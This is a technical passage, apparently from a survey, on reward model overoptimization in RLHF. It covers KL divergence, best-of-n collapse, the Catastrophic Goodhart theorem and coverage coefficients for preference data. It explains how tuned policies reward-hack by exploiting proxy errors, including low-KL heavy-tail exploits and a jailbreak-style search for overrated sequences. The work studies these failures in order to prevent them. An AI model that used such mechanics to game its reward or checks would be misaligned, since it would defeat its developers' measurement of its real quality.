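A small experiment shows that true reward can collapse after only a small increase in KL past its peak. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) set 60 tasks in which a program has to reproduce a hidden one. Programs use six operations, such as doubling or squaring, and true reward is the fraction of eight test cases a program passes. The proxy is a simple regression that scores a program by its length and the operations it contains, without running it. Random programs earned 0.079 on average. As $n$ grew, the true reward of the proxy's picks peaked near $n$ = 512, then dropped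 to 0.104 at $n$ = 2,048. Picks made by true reward instead earned 0.831 at the same $n$.

The formula puts the peak at 5.2 nats and the collapse at 6.6. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is much flatter around its peak. If it had peaked at 5.2 nats, it would have kept 98.5% of its gain at 6.6. In a companion test, the same kind of proxy initially picked programs worth 0.154 from pools of 512. Measured from that value, about two-thirds of the gain was gone by $n$ = 2,048.

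The collapse did not recur when Reddy M and Karmakar moved to a larger space of about 10 billion programs. The simple proxy's picks had a true reward of 0.191 at $n$ = 256 and 0.184 at $n$ = 4,096, a statistically insignificant fall. A stronger proxy's picks were still improving at $n$ = 4,096, where the KL is 7.3 nats. So at roughly the same KL, true reward collapsed with one proxy, leveled off with another and kept rising with a third.

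### What later replications found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, enough to follow best-of-n up to a KL divergence of 8 nats.

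Their theory gives a reason for the square root. Suppose that gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the initial policy chooses without regard to them. For any positive $t$, a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns this into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Eight nats therefore buy at most four standard deviations. A second ceiling comes from the preference data, because a policy can't reliably pick out good responses that the comparisons say nothing about. With $M$ comparisons, of which a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant to any given prompt, it is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. The amount of KL worth spending therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

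Aouad and colleagues filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached followed the square root of $\ln M$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across settings. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\ln M$ fitted about equally well. They also reweighted the sampled responses to imitate KL-penalized training, with similar results, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

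Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization trends across KL budgets for DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

It is less predictable whether true reward will start to fall within a practical range of KL. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations showed a clear rise followed by a clear fall, on a coding task where accuracy peaked at $n$ = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at $n$ = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on that task from $n$ = 2 onward, by as much as 17 points. The peak at $n$ = 2 corresponds to a KL of 0.2 nats, and the experiment ended at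 only 2.5 nats, so true reward might have fallen at higher KL for some of the other combinations.

The square-root rise and the benefits of larger reward models and more data have therefore held up fairly well. The downturn is less regular. It can come almost immediately or not at all within the ranges tested.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can fail badly while its KL stays close to zero, a failure they call *Catastrophic Goodhart* after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write proxy reward as true reward plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for a power law, and light-tailed otherwise.

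The proof takes a heavy-tailed proxy reward and builds a policy to exploit it:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the reference policy's probability of a response scoring above it.
2. Raise that probability to $c/t$, for some fixed $c$. Keep the relative proportions of responses the same on each side of the threshold.
3. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$.
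4. The KL cost is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ rises.

Because $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. The table shows the KL needed to gain at least 10 points this way when the reference's scores follow each of three distributions.

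| Threshold | Power law, $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ | Exponential, $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$ | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 5 million nats |

When scores are normally distributed, this strategy is very inefficient. By the same $\sqrt{2K}$ limit as before, gaining 10 points would take a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

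That limit also explains why true reward doesn't improve. If true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change when KL is close to zero, so nearly all the proxy gain must be error. The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. One can raise the probability of every response whose reward exceeds the threshold by the same factor, then calculate the token probabilities that produce this distribution.

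Light tails give the opposite result, provided that the error is also independent of true reward. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to

$$e^{(\text{true}+\text{error})/\beta} = e^{\text{true}/\beta}\cdot e^{\text{error}/\beta}.$$

If true reward and error are independent and the average of $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ is finite, the policy's distribution of true reward is the same as it would be with a perfect proxy. If true reward has no upper bound, it rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

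The assumption that errors are independent of true reward matters a lot here. Gui and colleagues analyze best-of-n when true reward is bounded and the errors are normal, hence light-tailed, but vary more for some responses than for others. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches the level where errors vary most. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, the highest scores mostly go to bad responses, and best-of-n does worse than picking at random. This happened in their simulations, in one case with a proxy that ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

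The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL would more likely both grow during ordinary training. Best-of-n can't produce such a policy, because its density ratio never exceeds $n$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n's proxy reward grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$ for a class of distributions that includes some moderately heavy tails. Two policies with the same KL can therefore carry very different risks.

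### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

A reward model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy could reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B.

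They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each reward model, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates a power law's exponent from the largest values in a sample. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stabilize as the number of values included varies.

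Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for text generated by Llama both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail. The result for Llama's text matters more, because a real reference policy produces text rather than random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate, using a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward, which is far from the low-KL exploit in the theorem.

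The evidence about these two reward models is reassuring but incomplete. It covers the tails of the scores, whereas the theorem's good case requires light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward, and the researchers doubt that independence holds in practice. Gao and colleagues' results support that doubt, because gold reward fell, which should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on true reward, for instance because responses with large positive errors also had features that made them bad. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall to the proxies failing on responses outside their training distribution. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has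 stopped helping.

The shape of the scores alone is therefore a poor guide. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt's scores to decide how aggressively to select. But when Gui and colleagues used the spread of the highest scores to predict where limiting $n$ would help, their predictions were no better than chance. A measure that checked the same high-scoring responses against correct answers predicted this very well.

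### What KL is good for

Estimating KL requires no human labels, no access to the reward model's internals and no assumptions about its errors. The log ratio for each sampled response can be computed exactly, apart from rounding, with at most one extra pass through the reference model. Averaging these log ratios over a batch gives an unbiased estimate of KL, which a developer can track throughout training. Chi-squared divergence can be harder to estimate because its average may depend on a few enormous ratios that a batch can miss.

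Within a single training recipe, KL divergence is often a useful sign of overoptimization. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains models to be less sycophantic. The first version of its method gained reward early, then collapsed into extremely short answers as KL rose. Two revised versions kept KL nearly flat and did not collapse.

Reddy M and Karmakar saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python, using a weak reward model that never ran the code. The share of tests that its programs passed climbed to 0.617, then fell to 0.063, while proxy reward rose. KL ended at 1.35. In an otherwise identical run, they regularly refitted the reward model using test results for a tenth of recent programs. That run finished with a pass rate of 0.397 and a KL of 0.096. When they refitted it using another model's assessments of the programs instead, the final pass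 rate was 0.288 and the KL was 0.443. Across the three runs, a lower final KL went with a higher final pass rate, though each setup was run only once.

KL is also more useful alongside proxy reward than alone. The exploit in the heavy-tail theorem would be invisible on a KL chart, but a 10-point jump in average proxy reward at a KL of only 0.02 nats would be hard to overlook. A small error like the one in Drift B would be easier to miss.

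### Current practice and moving references

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still gives the KL-penalized objective as standard for RLHF. Many developers of reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The version with KL regularization is widely used, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

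Others drop the KL penalty, including Yu and colleagues (2025) in *DAPO*, a recipe for training reasoning models. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Rewards in this kind of training often come from checking a final answer, which reduces the risk of errors from a learned score, although a checker can also have loopholes. Researchers can still measure KL without penalizing it, as Gao and colleagues did in their main runs.

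Removing the KL term can also cause problems unrelated to the reward model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse over training when rewards were sparse. That term measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch of responses, and was meant to keep the policy from moving too far while it reused the batch. This distance can stay small throughout training even as the policy moves far from its starting point.

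Some recipes keep a separate reference policy but periodically replace it with the latest policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's training and a method called ProRL as examples, and gives a reason for doing this. It describes a case in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six, yet basic policy-gradient training drives that probability almost to zero while average reward rises. Recovering then takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the starting policy doesn't prevent the drop, because a penalty weak enough to allow the eventual improvement is too weak to stop the early loss. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at each stage without permanently tying the policy to its starting point. The argument assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't imply that a learned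 reward model stays accurate during training.

Resetting the reference policy returns the KL reading to zero, but the reward model's training data do not change. Suppose a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, and each of ten stages shifts the mean in the same direction, with a KL of 1 nat between the start and end of the stage. If the reference is reset after each stage, the reading never exceeds 1 nat, and the stages add up to 10. The KL from the original reference is 100 nats, because KL grows with the square of the shift. If later stages had reversed earlier ones, it could be zero. The only way to know the KL from the original reference is to keep that reference and measure from it directly.

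Gao and colleagues considered a version of this in which developers also collect new judgments and train a new reward model at each stage. If $d$ adds up across stages and the coefficients stay the same, splitting a run into $k$ equal stages raises final gold reward by $\beta d \ln k$. That gain depends on the new reward models, so resetting the reference without retraining the reward model would produce the same low KL readings without the gain.

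KL readings can mislead if the units are unclear, because some training logs record the sum over a whole response and others record the average per token. A seemingly negligible 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, close to where true reward peaked in the six-operation programming task.

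## The case for counting only differences the reward model can express

The chi-squared bound is loose for Drift A because it allows for reward model errors anywhere, including on the harmless phrasing. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed dataset, get tighter bounds by restricting which errors are possible. They assume that the true reward belongs to the reward class, the set of reward functions that a given reward model could represent. Under this assumption, called realizability, every possible error is a difference between two functions in the class. So if a change in the policy leaves the average of every function in the class unchanged, it also leaves the average error unchanged.

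Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their word count and the number of sources they cite, and the true reward also depends only on those two things. If the policy switches from British to American spelling, many of its answers become much more likely, so density ratios become very large. But the reward model's average error stays the same if word counts and citation counts don't change.

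### The largest growth in squared error

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that captures this idea. In their setting, a policy makes a long series of decisions, and each function $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ estimates the total future reward from a given situation and action. The coefficient compares an arbitrary distribution $\nu$ with the data distribution $\mu$:

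$$\mathscr{C}(\nu;\mu,\mathcal{F},\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the immediate reward plus $f$'s discounted estimate of later rewards. The Bellman error, $f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, is zero everywhere only if the estimates are correct.

A model that gives one response to a prompt has no later steps, so the discount can be set to zero. Then $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is just the true reward $r^\star$, and the Bellman error is the ordinary error of a reward function. With the policy's outputs as $\nu$ and the judged responses as $\mu$, the coefficient becomes

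$$C(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f-r^\star)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-r^\star)^2\big]},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward class. If $C(\pi)$ is 4, then no reward function in the class has a mean squared error more than four times as large on the policy's outputs as on the judged responses.

This coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio. For any function $g$ that is never negative,

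$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, g\right] \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_\mu[g].$$

Setting $g=(f-r^\star)^2$ shows that the squared error of each $f$ grows by at most the maximum ratio, so the largest growth in the class does too. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this kind of guarantee folklore. The coefficient can also be far below the maximum ratio. In the spelling example it is 1, the same as when nothing has changed.

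The guarantee can still be useful when the data cover a few outputs badly. Xie and colleagues split the policy's distribution into a part that the data cover well and a remainder. The remainder adds to the possible error at most its probability times the disagreement, on those outputs, between reward functions that fit the data. In Drift B, the data cover about 99% of the policy's probability as well as they did under the reference. If the plausible reward functions disagree by 100 points on the other 1%, that part adds one point to the possible error.

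### Why preference data call for pairs

Pairwise judgments constrain only the error in the difference between the rewards of two responses. The squared-error coefficient is valid only if the data show how far a reward function is from the truth on each response.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare pairs in both halves of the fraction. Write $e=f-r^\star$ for the error of a reward function, and let judges compare a response $y_0$ drawn from $\mu_0$ with a response $y_1$ drawn independently from $\mu_1$. With a baseline distribution $\nu$, the preference version is

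$$C_{\mathrm{pref}}(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[e]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu_0,\,y_1\sim\mu_1}\big[(e(y_0)-e(y_1))^2\big]}}.$$

The numerator is the error in the policy's estimated advantage over the baseline, and any constant offset cancels. The denominator is the root-mean-square error on the gaps between judged responses. Zhan and colleagues use no absolute value and count only errors that underrate $\pi$, because in their analysis $\pi$ is a good policy that training should match. For a tuned policy, the main worry is instead that the reward model overrates it.

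If the baseline is $\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the maximum ratio of $\pi$ to $\mu_0$. The proof is nearly the same as before. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared numerator is at most the mean squared error in the gap between a response from $\pi$ and one from $\mu_1$. Replacing $\pi$ by $\mu_0$ shrinks that mean by at most a factor of the maximum ratio.

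The ratio in this bound is per trajectory, which for a language model means per response. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 500 tokens multiplies to about 39 billion for the whole response, and its square root is still about 198,000. Zhan and colleagues prove that substituting the per-token ratio fails in general. In some cases, no amount of preference data brings the shortfall in true reward to zero, even if every per-step ratio stays below a fixed cap and the true reward is a sum of single-step rewards. This can happen because the judges compare whole trajectories, and the data may not include trajectories that combine the right steps.

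When the reward class can represent any function, the coefficient often has an exact value. Suppose both judged responses come from the same distribution, which is also the baseline. The error in a judged gap then has twice the variance of the error on one response. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound for chi-squared, which some error always reaches, gives a coefficient of $\sqrt{\chi^2/2}$. Restricting the reward class can lower this value but cannot raise it.

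Zhan and colleagues build a training method around this coefficient. The method keeps every reward function that explains the judgments nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy whose smallest advantage over the baseline, across those reward functions, is largest. With $N$ judged pairs, the policy's shortfall against any target policy is proportional to that target's coefficient and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Finding this policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so they suggest replacing the restriction on reward functions with a penalty.

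### Reward hacking at a small KL divergence

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) uses the preference coefficient to analyze reward hacking that arises from sparse data. In one example, a policy chooses among three responses, two worth 1 and one worth 0. Each of the $N$ judged pairs has a $1/N$ chance of including the bad response and otherwise compares the two good ones. With a probability of at least 10%, the bad response appears exactly once and wins that comparison.

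Because the bad response won that one comparison, DPO raises its probability as far as the set of allowed policies permits. A policy that starts with 16% of its probability on the bad response, the lowest this set allows, ends with 33%. True reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67, yet the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.1 nats. The chi-squared variant of DPO fails in the same way when its penalty strength is at most 1/3. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that this does not contradict that method's guarantee, which assumes the judged responses came from the starting policy.

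The class-relative coefficient reveals the problem. Suppose the class can give each of the three responses any score, and let one of the good responses be the baseline. A one-point error on the bad response adds only $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the root-mean-square error on judged gaps, but it changes the tuned policy's average by a third of a point. The coefficient is therefore about $\sqrt{N}/3$, or 33 with 10,000 pairs. The coefficient grows as fast as the statistical error shrinks, so collecting more pairs in the same way does not improve the guarantee.

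Much of the improvement in detecting this drift comes from measuring against the judged data. The bad response makes up about one in 20,000 judged responses and a third of the policy's outputs, so its density ratio relative to the judged data is about 6,700. A developer could have spotted the drift from this ratio without knowing anything about the reward class, but not by measuring from the starting policy.

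Rashidinejad and Tian propose a training method called POWER. Like Zhan and colleagues' method, it trains the policy against an unfavorable reward that still fits the judgments. It uses a weighted form of entropy instead of a KL penalty. They prove that, if the true reward lies in the class, POWER's shortfall against any chosen policy is at most proportional to $(C_{\mathrm{pref}}^2+1)/\sqrt{N}$, plus a term for entropy. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{pref}}$ appears only in the analysis, so a developer can run the method without computing it.

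That guarantee applies only to what the data cover. In another example, the starting policy already favors a good response that judges have compared only once, and it lost that comparison. Training with either POWER or DPO lowers the policy's true reward from 0.58 to 0.33. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type II reward hacking. To reduce it, they add a procedure that keeps the policy's preferences near their starting point for rarely compared pairs.

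They tested the combined method on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. On prompts from HelpSteer2, a smaller preference dataset, the gain in length-adjusted win rate was 13.0 points with judgments of other models' responses and 6.3 points with judgments of the starting model's own responses. On the larger UltraFeedback, the gains were 4.5 and 4.8 points. Other models' responses cover the policy less well, so larger gains might be expected with them, but they appeared only on HelpSteer2. The starting models differed as well, so the results show that the method works but are weak evidence of how much of the gain came from handling poor coverage.

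### Average features in the linear case

The coefficient has a simple formula if the reward class is linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that a fixed function turns each response into a vector of features $\phi(y)$, and that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$. For a language model, the features would typically come from removing the model's last layer. Judgments reveal the weights through differences in features, which the following matrix summarizes:

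$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(y_1^i)-\phi(y_0^i)\big)\big(\phi(y_1^i)-\phi(y_0^i)\big)^{\top}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the policy's average features minus those of the baseline, and let $u$ be the error in the weights. The policy's average error then changes by $u\cdot\Delta$, while the root-mean-square error on judged gaps is $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$. Choosing the worst $u$ gives

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}} = \max_u \frac{|u\cdot\Delta|}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}} = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

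Suppose one feature measures length and the other measures hedging. The judged pairs differ much more in length (variance 1) than in hedging (variance 0.01). A policy that raises average length by 2 units scores $2/\sqrt{1}=2$, while one that raises average hedging by only 0.5 units scores $0.5/\sqrt{0.01}=5$.

The smaller shift is riskier because the judgments provide less information about it. If the reward model's error on judged gaps is 0.1 points, its weight on length can be wrong by at most 0.1 points per unit, but its weight on hedging can be wrong by as much as 1 point per unit. The average error could therefore change by 0.2 points for the longer answers and by 0.5 points for the hedged ones.

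Unlike KL, the formula can also help a developer decide which judgments to collect. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that a developer could choose pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover poorly. Suppose the data in the example contain 10,000 judged pairs, and the developer adds 1,000 that differ by one unit in hedging but have the same length. The variance in hedging rises to 0.1, and the hedging policy's score falls from 5 to about 1.6, while its KL divergence from the reference stays the same.

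The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose there are only two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Judgments between them provide no information about the first feature, because it is the same in both. Without a baseline, the coefficient for the response (1, 1) is infinite. Subtracting (1, 0) as the baseline leaves only the second feature, and the coefficient becomes 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

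They also prove a lower bound that supports this way of measuring coverage. For linear problems with $d$ features where the best policy's coefficient is at most $\Lambda$, every training method has a shortfall of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some of these problems, given enough judged pairs $n$. Their method of training against the least favorable plausible weights matches this rate. Training against the best-fitting weights can do much worse. In one example with four responses, its expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more no matter how many pairs the judges compare.

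A low score still doesn't mean that tuning has improved the policy. In a linear class, the proxy reward is one of the functions whose averages the coefficient compares. If the policy's average proxy reward has risen by three times the root-mean-square difference in proxy reward between judged responses, the coefficient is at least 3. Any policy that has gained proxy reward therefore scores above zero, and a policy that scores zero has gained no true reward either.

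### Drift A and Drift B revisited

If every function in the reward class gives a response the same score with and without Drift A's harmless phrasing, then each function has the same average under the tuned policy as under the reference. The numerator of the preference coefficient is therefore zero, and so is the coefficient, even though Drift A's chi-squared divergence is 999.

The coefficient can't miss drift B in this way. If drift B's reward model and the true reward both lie in the class, their difference singles out the overrated outputs, so the maximum in the coefficient must account for them. The same holds for any error that a reward model in the class actually makes.

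The table gives the preference coefficient for both drifts, assuming that the judged pairs and the baseline come from the reference policy. Both classes include functions that single out Drift B's overrated group.

| | Class that ignores the phrasing | Class with a feature for the phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Drift A | 0 | 22.4 |
| Drift B | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The order is finally right with the class that ignores the phrasing. For Drift B, the coefficient and chi-squared both give an exact bound of one point.

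But adding one feature for the phrasing moves Drift A from zero to 22.4. This is $\sqrt{999/2}$, the value for a class that can represent any function, so Drift A no longer has any advantage over chi-squared. The actual reward model is as accurate with the phrasing as without it, but the coefficient depends on the errors that reward models in the class could make. A reward model built from a language model processes every word of the response, so its class almost certainly includes functions that raise or lower the reward for a phrasing.

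### Removing the true reward from the formula

As defined, the coefficient also depends on the true reward $r^\star$, which is unknown. In the linear case, $r^\star$ drops out of the formula. In other cases, one can take the maximum over pairs of reward functions, treating each in turn as the true reward.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, define a quantity of this kind for a pair of responses. For two reward functions $f$ and $g$, let $D(y_1,y_2)$ be the gap that $f$ assigns to the pair minus the gap that $g$ assigns to it. The uncertainty of the pair is

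$$U(y_1,y_2) = \max_{f,g\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{D(y_1,y_2)}{\sqrt{\xi+\sum_i D(y_1^i,y_2^i)^2}},$$

where the sum runs over the pairs judged so far and $\xi$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The uncertainty is large if two functions nearly agree on all the judged pairs but disagree about the new one. Wu and colleagues use it during online training, where the policy can request new judgments. They add it to the reward as a bonus, which steers the policy toward responses that the existing judgments say little about.

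To apply this idea to a whole policy, one would replace the single pair with the policy's average advantage over a baseline. If the true reward $r^\star$ is in the class, the result is never smaller than the coefficient that uses $r^\star$, so it remains a valid bound. But it may be much larger, because it includes pairs of functions that are both far from $r^\star$.

The judgments can rule out some of those functions, leaving only the ones that fit the data about as well as the best one does. We can then measure directly, without the ratio, how much the remaining functions disagree about the policy's advantage over the baseline. Xie and colleagues show that the guarantee holds even when much of the policy's behavior lies outside the data, as long as the remaining functions agree there.

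Computing either quantity takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues say that finding the uncertainty in every round could be too demanding in practice, and they propose a second algorithm that avoids it. For a neural reward model, a developer would have to search for two networks that agree on the judged pairs and disagree as much as possible about the policy's outputs. If the networks are large enough to fit almost anything, the search will nearly always find two that do.

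### Very flexible reward models

The maximum over a larger class is at least as large as the maximum over a smaller one. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) shows that Xie and colleagues' coefficient rises to the maximum density ratio as the class grows richer. In the one-step case, if the class contains a function that is wrong about just one response, its squared error is multiplied by exactly that response's density ratio. A class with such a function for every response includes one for the response with the largest ratio, so the coefficient reaches that ratio.

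The coefficient can then be worse than a summary of the density ratio. In a simplified version of their example, one action appears once in 10,000 times in the data, and the policy takes it once in 100 times. The maximum ratio is 100, but the average ratio over the policy's own actions is only 1.98. A class that can score the two available actions freely has a squared-error coefficient of 100. The preference coefficient is about 0.7 if judged pairs and baseline both follow the data distribution. It is lower because it tracks the average error, which a large error on 1% of the policy's actions changes only to a limited extent.

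A developer who chooses a small reward class gets a low coefficient, but it is hard to believe that such a class contains the true reward. Enlarging the class makes realizability more plausible but brings the coefficient back up to the density ratio. Choosing among more functions also takes more judgments, which the guarantees of Zhan and colleagues account for in a separate term.

One solution is to count only the functions that training could plausibly produce. A network might be able to represent a reward function that adds 50 points for a certain phrasing, yet never learn it from ordinary judgments. In the linear case, adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance in $\Sigma$ can express this restriction by penalizing large errors in the weights. For Drift A with a feature for the phrasing, the score is 22.4 at $\lambda = 0$, 9.1 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.0 at $\lambda = 1$.

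The same class, data and policy can therefore look dangerous or harmless, depending on $\lambda$. One also has to multiply the lower score by a larger error term, which now includes $\lambda$ times the squared size of the error in the weights. The lower score gives a useful guarantee only if there is independent reason to think that training keeps those weights small.

In practice, training a reward model usually changes its features as well as its final weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers did this, and say they hold the features fixed only to simplify the analysis. They caution that their method may not be directly usable with neural networks, and regard the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute. On that view, KL is a rough stand-in for the class-relative coefficient.

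Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, try to bound Xie and colleagues' coefficient for neural networks. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Under this approximation, they prove that a network's output on a new input can differ from its output on the nearest training input by at most

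$$c\,\big(\sqrt{m\,d}+2d\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs, $m$ is the smaller of their norms and $c$ is a constant. Functions that training can reach therefore can't swing wildly close to the data, even if the network could in principle represent functions that do. From the same assumptions, they derive an upper bound on the coefficient for policies that stay near the data.

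In a simple test, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict future reward for an agent moving along a line. Errors were small for inputs between or just beyond the training points and larger for inputs farther away. They then used distance from the data to constrain the policy, and this method outperformed earlier ones on a standard set of simulated control tasks. This supports the idea that a policy can safely leave the data distribution where the network generalizes well. It doesn't show that the bound on the coefficient is tight, because the method uses the learned distance and never computes the coefficient.

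It is also unclear how the bound would apply to language. In a control task, states and actions are lists of physical quantities, so the straight-line distance between two of them has a physical meaning. Two responses can differ only by the word "not" and deserve opposite scores, or share hardly any words and deserve the same score. A distance between responses is useful here only if it reflects how the reward model represents them.

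## Integral probability metrics and divergences restricted to a function class

The coverage coefficient divides a policy's possible error by the error on the judged data, so it becomes infinite when those data reveal nothing about a change the policy has made. An integral probability metric leaves out the division. It is the largest gap between two distributions' averages of any function in a chosen set $\mathcal{F}$, the test functions:

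$$\gamma_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\big|.$$

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of the policy's outputs and $\mu$ the distribution of the judged responses. If the reward model's error $e$ equals $c$ times some test function in $\mathcal{F}$, then the average error changes by at most $c\,\gamma_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi,\mu)$ from $\mu$ to $\pi$. This bound follows from the definition of $\gamma_{\mathcal{F}}$ and doesn't require knowing which test function it is.

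*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu et al., 2009) lists several well-known distances that differ only in their test functions. Three of them matter most here.

| Metric | Test functions | Assumption about the reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between −1 and 1 | It never exceeds $c$ points in either direction |
| Wasserstein distance | Change by at most 1 per unit of distance between responses | It changes by at most $c$ points per unit of distance |
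| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Norm of at most 1 in the function space of a kernel | It has a norm of at most $c$ in that space |

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two responses are. Its function space consists of weighted sums of these similarities and the limits of such sums. Functions that vary smoothly with respect to the kernel have a small norm. The Wasserstein distance is also the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

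KL and chi-squared belong to a different family, the f-divergences, which average a function of the density ratio. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only nontrivial distance that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric.

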